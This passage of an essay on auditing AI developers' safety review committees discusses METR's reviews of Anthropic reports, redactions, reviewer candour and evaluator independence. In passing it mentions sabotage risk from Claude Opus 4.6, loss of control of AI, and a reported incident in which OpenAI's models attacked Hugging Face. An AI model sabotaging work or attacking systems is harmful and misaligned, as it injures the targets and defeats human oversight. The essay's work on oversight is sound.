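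METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR saw far more evidence in November than it had for its unredacted October review, but readers had to take more of the November review on trust.

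For a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft internal review. The internal review would be especially useful for judging a committee, since it shows what the company's own critics thought.

In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. This is good evidence that outside review can improve a company's written reasoning. The review had less chance of affecting the release, because Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February.

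### What an auditor of a committee would need

Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, doubts that "auditing" is yet the right word for outside work on the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra would rather outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

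A review committee is easier to audit than a model. An auditor can check whether the committee saw a project, what it recommended and what the company then did. This work could begin now, before anyone has agreed how to measure misalignment.

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Case list | Compares it with a release log that the committee does not keep | Launches that have no case |
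| Minutes and drafts | Follows each risk assessment from its first version to its last | An objection that disappears between drafts |
| Dissents | Interviews reviewers and project staff separately | Objections that are missing from the file |
| Overrides | Matches each recommendation with what the company launched | A launch against advice, with no written reason |
| Random sample of cleared projects | Has people who did not clear them review them again in full | Serious risks that the sorting step missed |

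The auditor should start from the release log rather than the committee's list, because a project that skipped review will not be on the list. If 5% of launches had no review, a random sample of 60 launches would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 2% had none, the auditor would need about 150. Checking whether a launch was reviewed may take minutes, but reviewing a cleared project again could take a specialist a week, so samples for repeat reviews will be smaller and provide weaker evidence. In both cases the auditor has to choose the sample.

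With this access, an auditor could settle the open questions about the Bard assessment and the advice on Astra.

The auditor should interview staff as well as read files. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives pushed for faster testing. An auditor who read only committee minutes might have missed both the staff concerns and the pressure from executives.

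### Confidentiality

Companies have real secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A committee's case list would also reveal unreleased products.

This is a good reason to limit what an auditor publishes, but a weak reason to limit what the auditor reads. An auditor could publish the number of cases, refusals, overrides, and launches that skipped review, and reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. Where a company insists on a redaction, METR's terms in November are a sensible minimum. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe and justify each redaction in the documents it covers, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full text for five years.

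The company still decides what counts as sensitive, and it may be tempted to label embarrassing information sensitive. Someone other than management should hear appeals against its decisions. The board's safety committee could do this, or a regulator where one has the power.

### Candour

Reviewers may say less if they know that people outside the company will read the minutes. Lawsuits make this worse, because the other side can demand internal documents. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and its lawyers might well prefer that no internal document contained the sentence "I think this is unsafe." Committees could respond by settling disagreements in unrecorded conversations and writing down only the result.

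American hospitals have a similar problem when doctors review each other's mistakes, because doctors may not speak freely if the records can be used in malpractice suits. Most states therefore protect these records at least in part. AI developers have no such general protection. A legislature could offer one on condition that an independent auditor sees everything, but the protection would also keep useful evidence from people whom a model had harmed.

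Many of the ethics staff in earlier interviews feared their own managers, whereas the argument about candour also assumes that reviewers mainly fear outsiders. A reviewer whose objection was dropped from a draft may be glad that an auditor will ask about it. Companies can reduce the risk to candour by having auditors read minutes on the premises and report dissents without names.

### Independence

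In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

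Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. This rule addresses financial ties better than personal ones. It also raises the question of whether Accenture, another evaluator Anthropic has named, is independent enough, because the two companies set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large customers.

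METR's record so far is evidence against the harshest version of the criticism. It has said that one Anthropic report was far from adequate and that another did not support its conclusion, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But these reviews did not stop Anthropic from launching a product. A better test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a product that Anthropic badly wants to sell.

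Cotra thinks publishing the evidence is the best protection, because other scientists can then judge the evaluators and a company gains less from choosing friendly ones. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this, with an appendix on its methods. The November assessment of Anthropic offers less of this protection, because outsiders cannot check a judgment whose main evidence is redacted. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports. Her company was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

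A safety auditor's independence depends largely on who can dismiss it. A board committee could appoint the auditor for a fixed term and pay for the work from a budget that management does not control. American listed companies must announce when they dismiss their accounting firm and disclose recent disagreements with it. A developer could voluntarily adopt the same rule for safety auditors, which would be little burden unless it wanted to dismiss one without public notice.
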